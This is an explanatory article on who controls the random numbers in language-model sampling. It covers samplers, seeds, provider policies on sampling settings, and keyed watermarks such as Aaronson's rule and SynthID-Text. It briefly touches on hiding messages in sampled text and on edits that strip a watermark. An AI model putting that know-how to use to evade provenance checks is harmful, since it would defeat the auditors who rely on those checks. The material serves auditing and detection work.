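# Who controls the random numbers when deployed language models write text

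## How a language model draws its next token

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries, according to Dylan Castillo's *Controlling randomness in LLMs* (2025). A separate, much smaller piece of code, the sampler, then uses these probabilities and some random numbers to choose one token. That token joins the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

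Readers don't see the random numbers behind an answer, and they usually don't need to. But anyone who chooses, knows or records those numbers can mark the text to recognise it later, reproduce it, tamper with it, or hide a message in it. This has become a practical matter because the text watermarks introduced under European Union law in 2026 replace the sampler's ordinary randomness with numbers that depend on a secret key.

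Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be" and only four tokens can follow: "sunny" with probability 0.5, "cloudy" with 0.3, "rainy" with 0.15 and "windy" with 0.05. These probabilities divide a line from 0 to 1 into four stretches: "sunny" covers 0 to 0.5, "cloudy" 0.5 to 0.8, "rainy" 0.8 to 0.95, and "windy" 0.95 to 1. If the random number is 0.62, it falls in the second stretch, so the next token is "cloudy", even though "sunny" was more likely. A random number of 0.31 would have produced "sunny", and 0.97 would have produced "windy", without any change in the model's calculation.

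### The settings that change the odds

Strictly speaking, the model outputs a raw score, or logit, for each token, and a formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature enters at this step. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between token scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows them. Castillo illustrates this with a made-up vocabulary of five tokens and a question about Chuck Norris's favourite dish. The leading answer, "Dynamite", has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 0.1, 0.58 at temperature 1 and 0.40 at temperature 2.

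The formula would divide by zero at temperature zero, so engineers handle that case separately. llama.cpp, an open-source program popular for running models on personal computers, discards every token except the one with the highest score (the code is in *llama-sampler.cpp*). vLLM, an open-source engine common on large servers, also takes the highest-scoring token whenever the temperature is below 0.00001. Under this method, called greedy decoding, controlling the random numbers has no effect on which token is chosen.

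Two further settings remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and drops the rest. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the probabilities of the remaining tokens are then scaled up proportionally so that they add up to 1. The table shows the four-token example under several settings, with the random number held at 0.62.

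| Setting | sunny | cloudy | rainy | windy | Token at 0.62 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | cloudy | 1.65 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | sunny | 1.17 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 | cloudy | 1.89 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | sunny | 0.95 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | cloudy | 1.43 |

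Temperature, top-k and top-p change the odds of each token, but the random number determines which one is drawn. Setting the temperature therefore doesn't give someone control of the draw, even though people often describe it as the control for randomness. The generator computes its whole sequence of random numbers from a starting value called the seed. Someone who knows only the settings can say that "cloudy" has a 30% chance, but they also need the random number to say whether "cloudy" will appear.

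The order in which a sampler applies temperature and top-p can also change which tokens remain. At temperature 0.5 the first two tokens hold 93% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.9 applied afterwards drops "rainy". If top-p is applied first, "rainy" stays. vLLM applies the temperature first, and so does the short sampler in *Source code for olmo_core.generate.sampling*, part of OLMo-core, a library for open research models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a server ran a model correctly, gives a sampler that filters first. Anyone who wants to repeat a draw needs to know which order the original code used.

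### Entropy, or how much there is to decide

The last column of the table gives the entropy of each distribution, a measure of how much real choice it leaves open. The formula is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The terms for the original four tokens are 0.500, 0.521, 0.411 and 0.216, which add up to about 1.65 bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit and an even choice among four tokens has 2, so this draw is roughly as uncertain as an even choice among three.

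Entropy varies a great deal from one token to the next. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The 44th U.S. president was Barack". The next token is almost certain to be "Obama". If top-p then leaves only that candidate, llama.cpp returns it without using a random number, so control over the randomness has no effect there. Over a longer passage, entropy adds up quickly. Twenty tokens at 1.65 bits each come to 33 bits, slightly more than a 32-bit seed can hold.

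### Two ways to make the draw

The line of end-to-end stretches is already a working sampler. Its name is inverse transform sampling. Write $C_i$ for the running total $p_1+\dots+p_i$ and $u$ for a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sampler returns the first token whose running total exceeds $u$:

$$t=\min\{i : C_i>u\}$$

This method gives the intended probabilities because a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls in any stretch of that range with a probability equal to the stretch's length. llama.cpp uses it, with one random number per draw.

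vLLM normally uses a different method, the Gumbel-max trick, which Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity*, describe as a way to sample directly from unnormalised log-probabilities. The sampler gives every candidate its own random number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, converts it into noise, adds the noise to the candidate's score and takes the highest total:

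$$t=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T}+g_i\right),\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log r_i)$$

An equivalent version skips the double logarithm. It sets $q_i=-\log r_i$, which follows an exponential distribution, and picks the token with the largest $p_i/q_i$. The logarithm of that ratio is $\log p_i+g_i$. Since $\log p_i$ differs from $z_i/T$ by the same constant for every token, both versions pick the same token.

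It is less obvious that this produces the right odds. Turn the ratio upside down and read $q_i/p_i$ as a waiting time, as if each token had an alarm clock that rings at a random moment and the first to ring wins. A token with probability $p_i$ has a clock that rings at rate $p_i$. The chance that clock $i$ rings at time $t$ while all the others are still silent is $p_i e^{-p_i t}$ multiplied by $e^{-p_j t}$ for every other token $j$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the product is simply $p_i e^{-t}$, and adding this up over all times gives

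$$\int_0^\infty p_i e^{-t}\,dt=p_i$$

In the weather example, suppose the four random numbers are 0.62, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.20. The ratios are then about 1.05, 0.33, 1.42 and 0.03, so "rainy" is chosen despite its probability of only 0.15, because its random number happened to be high. The odds are the same as before, but the draw uses one random number per candidate, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 100,000 of them. Karvonen and colleagues explain that this method is still the more efficient one on graphics chips. It also avoids computing the softmax, as the AI software company Modular notes in the documentation for its own engine.

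Karvonen and colleagues and Mächtle and colleagues both list the Transformers library under inverse transform, but that label may be out of date. The library, from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, leaves the draw to general-purpose frameworks such as PyTorch, as a Hugging Face contributor explains in the forum thread *Sampling*. A PyTorch code change titled *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial* moved single draws onto a separate, faster code path.

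PyTorch users have encountered what looks like the effect of that change. In the forum thread *Odd result using multinomial num_samples 1 vs larger sizes*, by Elrick and Frank, John Elrick fixed a seed and sampled from 27 options. When he asked for a single sample he got option 10, but when he asked for two or more, the first was option 13. K. Frank found the discrepancy in PyTorch 2.0.0 but not in version 1.13.1. The new version still sampled correctly. When Frank made six million single draws from three options with probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, they came up 999,666, 2,000,187 and 3,000,147 times. Two statistically correct samplers can therefore produce different results from the same seed, so reliably reproducing a result requires the exact sampling code as well as the seed.

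vLLM has a split of this kind inside a single program. On Nvidia chips, when top-k or top-p is on and no request has set its own seed, it can hand the draw to a faster sampler whose results match the standard one only statistically. As soon as a request does set a seed, vLLM goes back to the standard sampler and gives that request a generator of its own.

### Where the random numbers come from

The numbers ordinarily come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a seed into a long, repeatable sequence. llama.cpp uses the Mersenne Twister, which has long been used in scientific computing. It keeps a large internal state, updates it at every step and computes the next number from it. The results pass most statistical tests for randomness, but anyone who has 624 consecutive raw outputs can work out the state and predict every number that follows.

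vLLM on graphics chips relies on Philox, according to Mächtle and colleagues. Philox is a counter-based generator, meaning that it computes the thousandth number directly by scrambling the seed together with the number 1,000, without the 999 before it. That suits chips that do thousands of calculations at once. One of vLLM's samplers shows the idea plainly. It mixes the request's seed with the token's position in the text, mixes the result with each candidate's place in the vocabulary, and turns what comes out into Gumbel noise. Philox is built for speed and statistical quality, and it doesn't promise secrecy either.

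As far as cryptographers know, no feasible computation can predict a cryptographic generator's next number, or tell its output from true randomness, without the seed. This protection fails if the seed is easy to guess. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a computer can try them all.

Hardware randomness comes from physical noise, such as tiny irregularities in a circuit's timing. It has no seed, so anyone who wants to repeat a draw later must store the random numbers. Programs usually use hardware randomness to seed an algorithm. If the user of llama.cpp doesn't choose a seed, the program takes one from the computer's random device, or from the system clock if that device doesn't provide true randomness.

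A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and any input and returns a number. The same key and input always give the same number, but the results look random to anyone without the key. Unlike a generator, which produces one stream in a fixed order, a pseudorandom function can be applied to any input, including the last few tokens of a text. Watermarking schemes depend on this property.

### One seed, one text

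The prompt fixes the probabilities for the first token, and the seed fixes the first random number (or, in vLLM, the first batch of them). Together they determine the first token. That token and the prompt then fix the probabilities for the second, the generator supplies its next number, and the process repeats until the answer ends. As Mächtle and colleagues write, the sequence of tokens is "a deterministic function of the seed".

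Castillo tested this with a single token. He asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, for a joke about dogs. The model gave "Why" a probability of 0.68 as the opening word and "Sure" 0.32. With the seed at 42, the sampler picked "Sure", the less likely word, in all 100 runs. Without a seed, both words turned up. GPT-4.1-nano, which ran on OpenAI's servers, also gave the same output in all 100 runs with seed 42, though OpenAI doesn't guarantee this. A single token is an easy test, but the first draw can change every later distribution, because a joke that opens with "Sure" gives the model a different text to continue from than one that opens with "Why".

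All of this assumes that the probabilities also stay fixed. On real servers, tiny rounding differences shift them from run to run, which sometimes changes which token the model draws.

### Who is involved

Up to five parties can be involved in a draw. For example, an insurer might answer customers' questions with a chatbot built on Kimi K2. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which trained the model and released it for others to run, is the developer. The insurer has no suitable servers, so it pays a cloud company, the host, to run the model. The insurer is the deployer because it built the model into a service, and the customer typing a question is the user. An auditor is anyone entitled to check the outputs or the process, such as an insurance regulator or an evaluator under contract.

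In the EU's AI Act, "provider" means the developer, but engineers, including Karvonen and colleagues, often use it to mean the host.

The distinction matters in practice. Karvonen and colleagues cite checks in which Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, compared how each host's copy of the model called outside software tools. Some hosts reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version, so an insurer that buys "Kimi K2" from two hosts may get noticeably different services. Moonshot was also acting as an auditor when it ran those checks. Roles combine in other ways too. OpenAI both develops and hosts GPT models, and someone running llama.cpp on a laptop is host, deployer and user at once.

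In the insurer's case, the sampler runs on the host's machines. Moonshot's training shaped the probability of each word the customer reads, but the company never handles the random numbers used to select those words. The insurer sees the finished text and any settings the host exposes.

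## What it means to control a random draw, and who can do so today

The cloud company in the insurer's example runs the sampler, but it may not be the only one with a hold on the randomness. The insurer might be able to send a seed with each question. The customer can ask again if she dislikes an answer, and a regulator might later demand the server's logs. It therefore makes sense to split control into five powers:

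- Choosing: setting the random number, or the seed that produces it.
- Predicting: knowing the number before the sampler uses it.
- Discarding: seeing the result, throwing it away and having the sampler draw again.
- Recording: keeping the number, or enough information to recompute it.
- Showing: convincing someone else that the sampler really used that number.

Someone who sets the random number can choose the word if she can also see the probabilities. In the weather example, she can set the number to 0.97 to get "windy". Someone who sends seed 42 to a company's server can't see the probabilities, so she can't predict which word will come out. Once she has seen the answer, though, she can get it again by sending the same seed, provided the server uses the seed and nothing else has changed.

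Someone can also predict a number without choosing it. For example, llama.cpp sometimes takes its seed from the system clock, so anyone who knows roughly when the program started has a fairly short list of seeds to try. Nobody can choose or predict hardware noise, but the host can still save it.

A host's log doesn't by itself prove which random number the host used. If the log lists 0.62 as the number behind "cloudy", an auditor who recomputes the probabilities will find that 0.62 does produce "cloudy", but so does every other number between 0.5 and 0.8, and the host could have logged any of them. A false seed is harder to pass off when the text is longer. A randomly chosen seed reproduces a typical 20-token passage, at 1.65 bits per token, with a probability of about $2^{-33}$. There are $2^{32}$ possible 32-bit seeds, so on average about 0.5 wrong seeds would reproduce the passage by chance.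 For 40 tokens, that average drops to $2^{32}\times2^{-66}=2^{-34}$, or about one in 17 billion. A seed that reproduces a long answer is therefore almost certainly the one that generated it, but the auditor couldn't tell from the match whether the host had tried a thousand seeds before choosing that one.

### Regenerate buttons, logs and temperature settings

A customer who presses "regenerate" can only discard an answer and get another. She can't choose or predict the random numbers behind the next one, and she never sees them. The host can also discard text without her seeing it, by generating five answers and sending one, or by rejecting a single token halfway through a sentence. Discarding can give a lot of control, because repeated tries make it more likely that the person choosing gets what they prefer.

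Some interfaces have made it easier to discard answers by returning several for one request. Newer OpenAI models reject this option, even when the customer asks for just one answer, according to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference for its older chat interface. Google doesn't support its own version of the option in Gemini 3 and later models, according to its *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Customers can still send the same request several times and discard the answers they don't want.

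A host may log seeds that its customers choose and send. Because it has the model and receives each seed before the model starts writing, it could also work out the whole answer in advance. If it received the seed only after the answer was finished, it could record the seed but not predict the answer. The host could also ignore the customer's seed and use a different one, so a customer on someone else's server controls the choice only as long as the host uses the seed it was sent.

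In keyed sampling, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine the random numbers, so anyone with the key can recompute them from the finished text without having logged them.

A deployer who sets the temperature but not the seed can still discard a result by asking again. Setting the temperature adds none of the five powers, since it only changes the odds. Extreme settings remove the random draw rather than giving the deployer control of it, because they leave only one possible token. Temperature zero does this, as does a top-p of 0.000001, which a contributor to the developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* recommends because it leaves only the most likely token. OpenAI also documents a "bias" that customers can add to the score of any token, and a bias of 100 can force the model to use that token.

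Someone who runs an open model on her own machine has all five powers. She can set the seed, run the model ahead of time to see what it will write, throw answers away and record the seeds she used. She can also give a seed and her settings to anyone with the same model, who can rerun it and compare the results but still has to take her word that she didn't try other seeds first. Customers of a hosted model have only the powers that the host gives them through its interface.

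### OpenAI's seed, from 2023 to 2026

On November 6, 2023, OpenAI began letting developers add a seed, a whole number of their choice, to a request. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) explains that repeating the seed with the same prompt and settings would produce mostly the same output. At first, only one version each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 supported this.

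Each reply also came with a new field, system_fingerprint, a short code identifying the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced it. OpenAI expected to update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. If the fingerprint changed, customers could tell that an old seed might no longer reproduce the old answer.

OpenAI promised only to "make a best effort to sample deterministically", and its own demonstration shows that the output can still vary when the seed is fixed. The company asked GPT-3.5 five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with the seed set to 123 and the temperature set to zero. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but only two had the same text. The replies ranged from 72 to 113 tokens.

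The five replies were at least more alike than five earlier ones generated without a seed. The average measured difference in meaning between the first reply and the rest fell from 0.114 to 0.045. OpenAI credited the seed, but it had also lowered the temperature from 0.7 to zero between the two rounds, and at temperature zero a seed normally has no effect. The lower temperature probably caused most of the change, and the demonstration doesn't show that the seed caused any of it.

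Even a seed that worked perfectly would only have let customers choose a draw blindly. A customer who sends no seed can't find out afterwards which one the server used, because none of the ten fields in OpenAI's reply format contains it. The fingerprint identifies the server's set-up, which helps a customer judge whether a repeat could work, but it contains no information about the draw.

By November 2026 OpenAI had marked both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated in Chat Completions, the interface where they first appeared. Deprecated features still exist, but customers shouldn't build on them because the company may remove them. The best-effort promise still appears next to the deprecation label, in the same words as in 2023. OpenAI now directs new projects to another interface, Responses, where the developer who started the forum thread found no way to set a seed. As late as June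 2026, OpenAI's *Advanced usage* documentation still included instructions for using the seed to get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.

Castillo got 100 identical one-token replies from GPT-4.1-nano with a fixed seed, which suggests that the seed removed most of the variation, at least in very short answers. It was never enough for anyone who needed to reproduce a long answer word for word. Still, a contributor to the same thread went too far in calling the seed a false promise because the models' probabilities change from run to run anyway.

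### Google and Cohere

Google makes much the same promise as OpenAI. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, Google makes a best effort to return the same output when the seed is fixed, but doesn't guarantee it, and its servers use a random seed by default. Google's *Gemini Interactions API*, the reference for a newer interface, also lists a seed option "for reproducibility".

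Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, makes the stronger promise that using the same seed in consecutive requests will produce the same tokens. In its example, a customer asks twice for a random word with seed 45 and gets "onomatopoeia" both times. Two short matching answers are weak evidence for such a firm promise. Cohere also warns that model updates may invalidate a seed, so a customer can use one for debugging today but can't count on it for an investigation next year.

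The companies also disagree about temperature zero. Cohere writes that this setting always produces the same output, whereas Google Cloud says the output may vary slightly. OpenAI's Mars replies varied at temperature zero, so Google's wording looks safer, although Cohere's servers may behave differently.

Google has kept the seed but is withdrawing the settings that shape the odds. *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* strongly advises customers not to change temperature, top-p or top-k on that model. In July 2026, with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google deprecated all three settings. Its servers ignore them on those two models, and future generations will return an error. OpenAI, by contrast, has deprecated the seed but still documents a temperature between 0 and 2, with a warning that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

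For customers who want more determinism, Google recommends a system instruction (standing text that the deployer adds to every conversation) with explicit rules. A good instruction can make one continuation much more likely than the others. It can't fix the random number, and that matters more than it might seem. Two independent draws from the same distribution agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

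For the four weather words this comes to 0.365. Suppose an instruction gave the most likely token a 98% chance at every step. Two independent runs would then agree on any one token about 96% of the time, but on all of the first 100 tokens less than 2% of the time. This would be a problem for an investigator trying to reproduce a particular answer, but it may not matter to an insurer that only needs its chatbot to send the right claims form every time.

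### Anthropic removes the sampling settings

Anthropic has gone further than Google. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Starting with that model, Anthropic returns an error whenever a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. According to the documentation for Anthropic's Ruby code library, Anthropic still accepts a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99 or more so that some older software keeps working, but it rejects any top-k.

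Anthropic explains the change only briefly in its migration guide. It recommends prompting to guide the model's behaviour, and it reminds customers who had used temperature zero for determinism that the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs". The reminder is accurate, but it's a weak argument for removing the setting, because temperature zero made repeats much more likely, while at temperature 1 a long answer will hardly ever come out the same way twice. The recommendation to use prompts offers an alternative, which isn't quite a reason for the removal either.

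Anthropic still enforces the rule on current models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. The interface for Fable 5.1 is the same as Fable 5's in this respect, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists no change that restores the settings. In late November 2026, Anthropic's general reference, whose examples already included Claude Fable 5.2, had no entry for temperature, top-p, top-k or a seed.

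Customers of these models can't choose the random number, change the odds through the sampler or switch the draw off, but they can ask again. This restriction also affects watermarking, because a watermark based on keyed sampling needs some randomness, and a deployer who sets the temperature to zero removes it. If customers can't lower the temperature, the host keeps that randomness. This effect isn't evidence of why Anthropic introduced the restriction.

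### Cloud partners and intermediaries

Many deployers reach a closed model through a cloud company, and the developer's restrictions tend to come with it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers of that model can't set top-k at all, and the only values they can send for the other two settings are a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models, has a seed option in preview and describes it in the same best-effort terms as OpenAI. Microsoft adds that a higher limit on reply length generally makes the result less deterministic, which fits how sampling works, since each extra token is another chance for two runs to diverge.

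OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies, silently ignores any temperature a customer sends for Opus 4.7. Anthropic would return an error message for a request with a temperature of 0.2, but through OpenRouter the request succeeds and the model writes at the default temperature. The deployer may still believe that she has made her chatbot more predictable.

It can also be hard to tell who the host is. Google Cloud customers can buy a version of Opus 5.5 that Anthropic manages or one that Google manages. AWS customers can get the model through Bedrock or a separate Claude Platform.

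Record-keeping also differs. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5.1 on its own service. When Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock, AWS told customers that retained data would leave its security boundary so that Anthropic could look for patterns of misuse. For Fable 5.1, Amazon itself keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, according to the cloud consultancy Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*. An investigator can see what the model wrote from a stored prompt and answer, but can't tell whether the sampler drew it fairly without the random numbers.

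### Who holds which power

The table shows which of the five powers each party has in three common arrangements. Companies publish the settings they accept but seldom explain who can access the sampler, so the entries for hosts rest on the inference that whoever runs the servers can change the code that makes the draw. Users don't have a row because they can only discard results, and only if the deployer lets them ask again. Auditors start with none of the powers and depend on what the other parties give them.

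Publishing a model's weights makes the most difference in the columns for predicting and showing. A deployer who sends a seed to the host of an open model can run the model herself to see roughly what the host should return, then compare that with what it does return. Outsiders can make the same comparison if they know the host's sampling code and settings.

| Arrangement | Party | Choose | Predict | Discard | Record | Show |
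|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the developer's service | Developer, who is also the host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to auditors who get access to the model |
| Closed model on the developer's service | Deployer | By seed, at some services | No | By asking again | Only a seed it sent | No |
| Closed model through a cloud partner | Whichever company runs the servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only to auditors who get access to the model |
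| Closed model through a cloud partner | Developer, if the cloud company runs the servers | Only through code it supplies | Only through code it supplies | Only through code it supplies | Only if the cloud company shares its logs | Only with the cloud company's help |
| Closed model through a cloud partner | Deployer | By seed, at some services | No | By asking again | Only a seed it sent | No |
| Open model on a third-party host | Developer | No | No | No | No | No |
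| Open model on a third-party host | Host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | To anyone who can run the same model and sampler |
| Open model on a third-party host | Deployer | By seed, if the host accepts one | If it sent the seed and can run the same model and sampler | By asking again | Only a seed it sent | If it sent the seed, to anyone who can run the same model and sampler |

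## How a secret key in the sampler marks text

Keyed sampling changes only the source of the sampler's random numbers, not the model. The text looks ordinary to anyone without the key, but a key holder can check for the mark by recomputing those numbers from the finished text and testing whether the words fit them better than expected by chance.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives an example of a choice that can carry a mark. The sentence "The weather today was cold and" can continue with "overcast" or "grey", and readers will hardly care which. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. (Anthropic gives no probabilities, so these are made up.)

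The sampler takes the last four tokens, "today was cold and", and feeds them into a pseudorandom function along with the key and each candidate $v$. The function returns a number $r(v)$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, say 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.9 for "grey". The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

$$r(v)^{1/p(v)}$$

For "overcast" this is $0.5^{1/0.6}\approx0.315$, and for "grey" it is $0.9^{1/0.4}\approx0.768$, so the next word is "grey". The sampler would have chosen "overcast" if its number had been above 0.854 instead of 0.5. If the sentence had begun "The weather yesterday", the function would have received different tokens and returned different numbers, and the sampler might well have chosen "overcast".

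This rule is equivalent to the Gumbel-max trick. The logarithm of $r^{1/p}$ is $-q/p$, where $q=-\log r$, so the token with the largest value has the smallest $q/p$, which means its alarm clock rings first. The key changes only the source of $r$. As long as the numbers look uniformly random, "overcast" is still chosen 60% of the time over many different contexts.

Whether that condition holds depends on the function. The theory assumes a cryptographic one, but the watermark built into vLLM uses Philox, which has no guarantee of secrecy, as *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out. Philox's numbers are random enough to give the right odds, but there is no proof that a determined outsider couldn't work out the pattern.

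The host also has to decide how many preceding tokens the numbers should depend on. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who devised the rule, discussed this choice on the podcast AXRP (2023). If the numbers depended on none, the model would favour the same words everywhere, and people might notice. If they depended on hundreds, changing one word would spoil the numbers for hundreds of tokens after it. Aaronson settled on groups of five tokens, the new one and the four before it.

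### Finding the mark

To test a text, the detector recomputes $r$ for each token that actually appears and adds up the scores:

$$S=\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln(1-r_t)$$

In the example, "grey" adds $-\ln 0.1\approx2.30$, whereas "overcast" would have added only 0.69. The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. The formula omits the probabilities because the detector doesn't have them.

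If the text is unmarked, its words don't depend on the key, and each $r_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The score of one token exceeds $s$ when $r_t$ exceeds $1-e^{-s}$, which happens with probability $e^{-s}$, so the score follows an exponential distribution with mean and variance 1. The means and variances of independent scores add, so an unmarked text of $n$ tokens scores $n$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$. A human-written passage of 100 tokens will usually score between 90 and 110.

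The total for unmarked text follows a gamma distribution exactly, so a detector can calculate how often such text would reach a given score. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, reports a test of such calculations on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The false alarm rates closely matched the theory down to about 1 in 10,000. The detector counted each combination of context and token only once, because a repeated phrase gets the same score and adds no new evidence.

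### How much text a detector needs

Suppose every choice is between two equally likely tokens. The sampler then picks whichever has the larger $r$, which is also the one with the larger score. For unmarked text the score behaves like the ringing time of one alarm clock, but here it behaves like the later of two. The first of the two clocks rings after half a unit of time on average, and the other takes one more unit, so a marked token scores 1.5 instead of 1. The total for $n$ tokens is therefore about $n/2$ higher than for unmarked text. Measured in standard deviations of unmarked text, the gap is

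$$z=\frac{1.5n-n}{\sqrt n}=\frac{\sqrt n}{2}$$

For a false alarm rate of 1%, the score has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text if the totals follow a bell curve, which gives $n\approx22$ tokens. High totals are somewhat more common than a bell curve implies, so the exact answer is 27 tokens. At that length the detector catches only about half of marked texts, because the average marked text just reaches the threshold and about half score lower. Catching 98% takes about 90 tokens.

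Cutting the false alarm rate from one in a hundred to one in a million requires text only about four and a half times as long. At the lower rate, the detector needs about 120 even choices to catch half of marked texts.

Usually the possible tokens aren't equally likely, though. Sander and colleagues show that if the chosen token had probability $p$, its expected score is the harmonic number at $1/p$. A token chosen from four equally likely ones scores $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\approx2.08$ on average. A token with probability 1 has an expected score of exactly 1, the same as unmarked text. The sampler would have picked it whatever its number was, so its number carries no information about the key.

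Nearly certain tokens also carry little of the mark. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and a rival has 0.01, the average score is about 1.05. A text made entirely of such choices would need about 2,400 tokens, rather than 27, to give the detector the same 50% chance of detecting the mark at a 1% false alarm rate. Aaronson proved more generally that the number of tokens needed grows with $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the average entropy per token, and with $\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the amount of text needed. Aaronson told AXRP that a list of the first 200 prime numbers can carry almost no mark.

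Real answers fall in between. Sander and colleagues used the TextSeal watermark while GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 6,000 questions in five languages. The detector caught 63.3% of the answers, which averaged 150 tokens, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. With 150 even choices and a single key, it would have caught more than 99%.

A detector can recover some of this loss by giving predictable tokens less weight. It then needs a model, as well as the key and the text, to estimate which tokens were predictable, but this doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text. In Meta's tests on Qwen 3.5-27B, the chance of an unmarked text matching the score of a typical marked text was about 1 in 63,000 without weighting. Weighting with a compressed model about a thirtieth of the size lowered that to about 1 in 1.6 million, and weighting with the original model lowered it to about 1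 in 160 million.

### From Aaronson's rule to tournament sampling

Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that he devised the rule soon after he began a leave at OpenAI in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Other people had thought of marking text by slightly changing the tokens' probabilities, which risks making the text worse. He realised that a watermark could leave those probabilities unchanged and use only the random choice of token. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype.

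A weakness of this rule is that the same context always produces the same random numbers, so someone who sends the same prompt many times will see suspiciously little variety. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir, sets a much stricter standard. A watermark is undetectable if no feasible computation can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one without the key, even after many queries chosen by the tester.

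Their scheme treats text as a string of zeros and ones. It draws the first stretch with ordinary randomness until that stretch contains enough entropy that no other answer is likely to begin the same way. For each later bit, it feeds this opening and the current position into a pseudorandom function, and writes a 1 if the result is below the model's probability of a 1. Since two answers almost never share an opening, they almost never share random numbers. But changing one word in the opening changes every number after it, as Guo and colleagues note, so a single edit there can remove the whole mark.

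In *Robust Distortion-Free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues designed a watermark to survive edits. Their sampler takes its random numbers from a long secret list, starting at a random place for each answer. The numbers don't depend on earlier words, so replacing one word doesn't affect the watermark in the rest of the text. But the detector has to search for the part of the list that fits the text, which takes more computation. Repeated answers are also only approximately as varied as they would be without the watermark.

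Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, goes back to computing numbers from the last few tokens but changes how the sampler uses them. Dathathri, See and colleagues describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024). Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic has adopted a version for Claude.

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament:

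1. The sampler draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's own probabilities, where $m$ is the number of rounds. Likely tokens appear many times.
2. The key and the last four tokens give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, with a separate set of scores for each round.
3. The candidates meet in random pairs. The one with the higher score in that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
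4. After $m$ rounds one candidate is left, and it becomes the next token.

The paper's experiments generally used 30 rounds, which would mean drawing more than a billion candidates for every token. Software can avoid this by updating the probabilities after each round. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) gives the formula for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. For scores of 0 or 1 it's even simpler. Let $G$ be the total probability of the tokens that score 1. A token with probability $p$ can fill either place in a pair. If it scores 1, it beats every opponent that scores 0 and half of those that score 1, so its new probability is

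$$2p\left(1-G+\tfrac{G}{2}\right)=p(2-G)$$

By the same reasoning, a token that scores 0 ends up with probability $p(1-G)$. The table shows one round applied to the weather example from the first section, for two opposite sets of scores.

| | sunny | cloudy | rainy | windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| "Cloudy" and "windy" score 1 | 32.5% | 49.5% | 9.75% | 8.25% |
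| "Sunny" and "rainy" score 1 | 67.5% | 10.5% | 20.25% | 1.75% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
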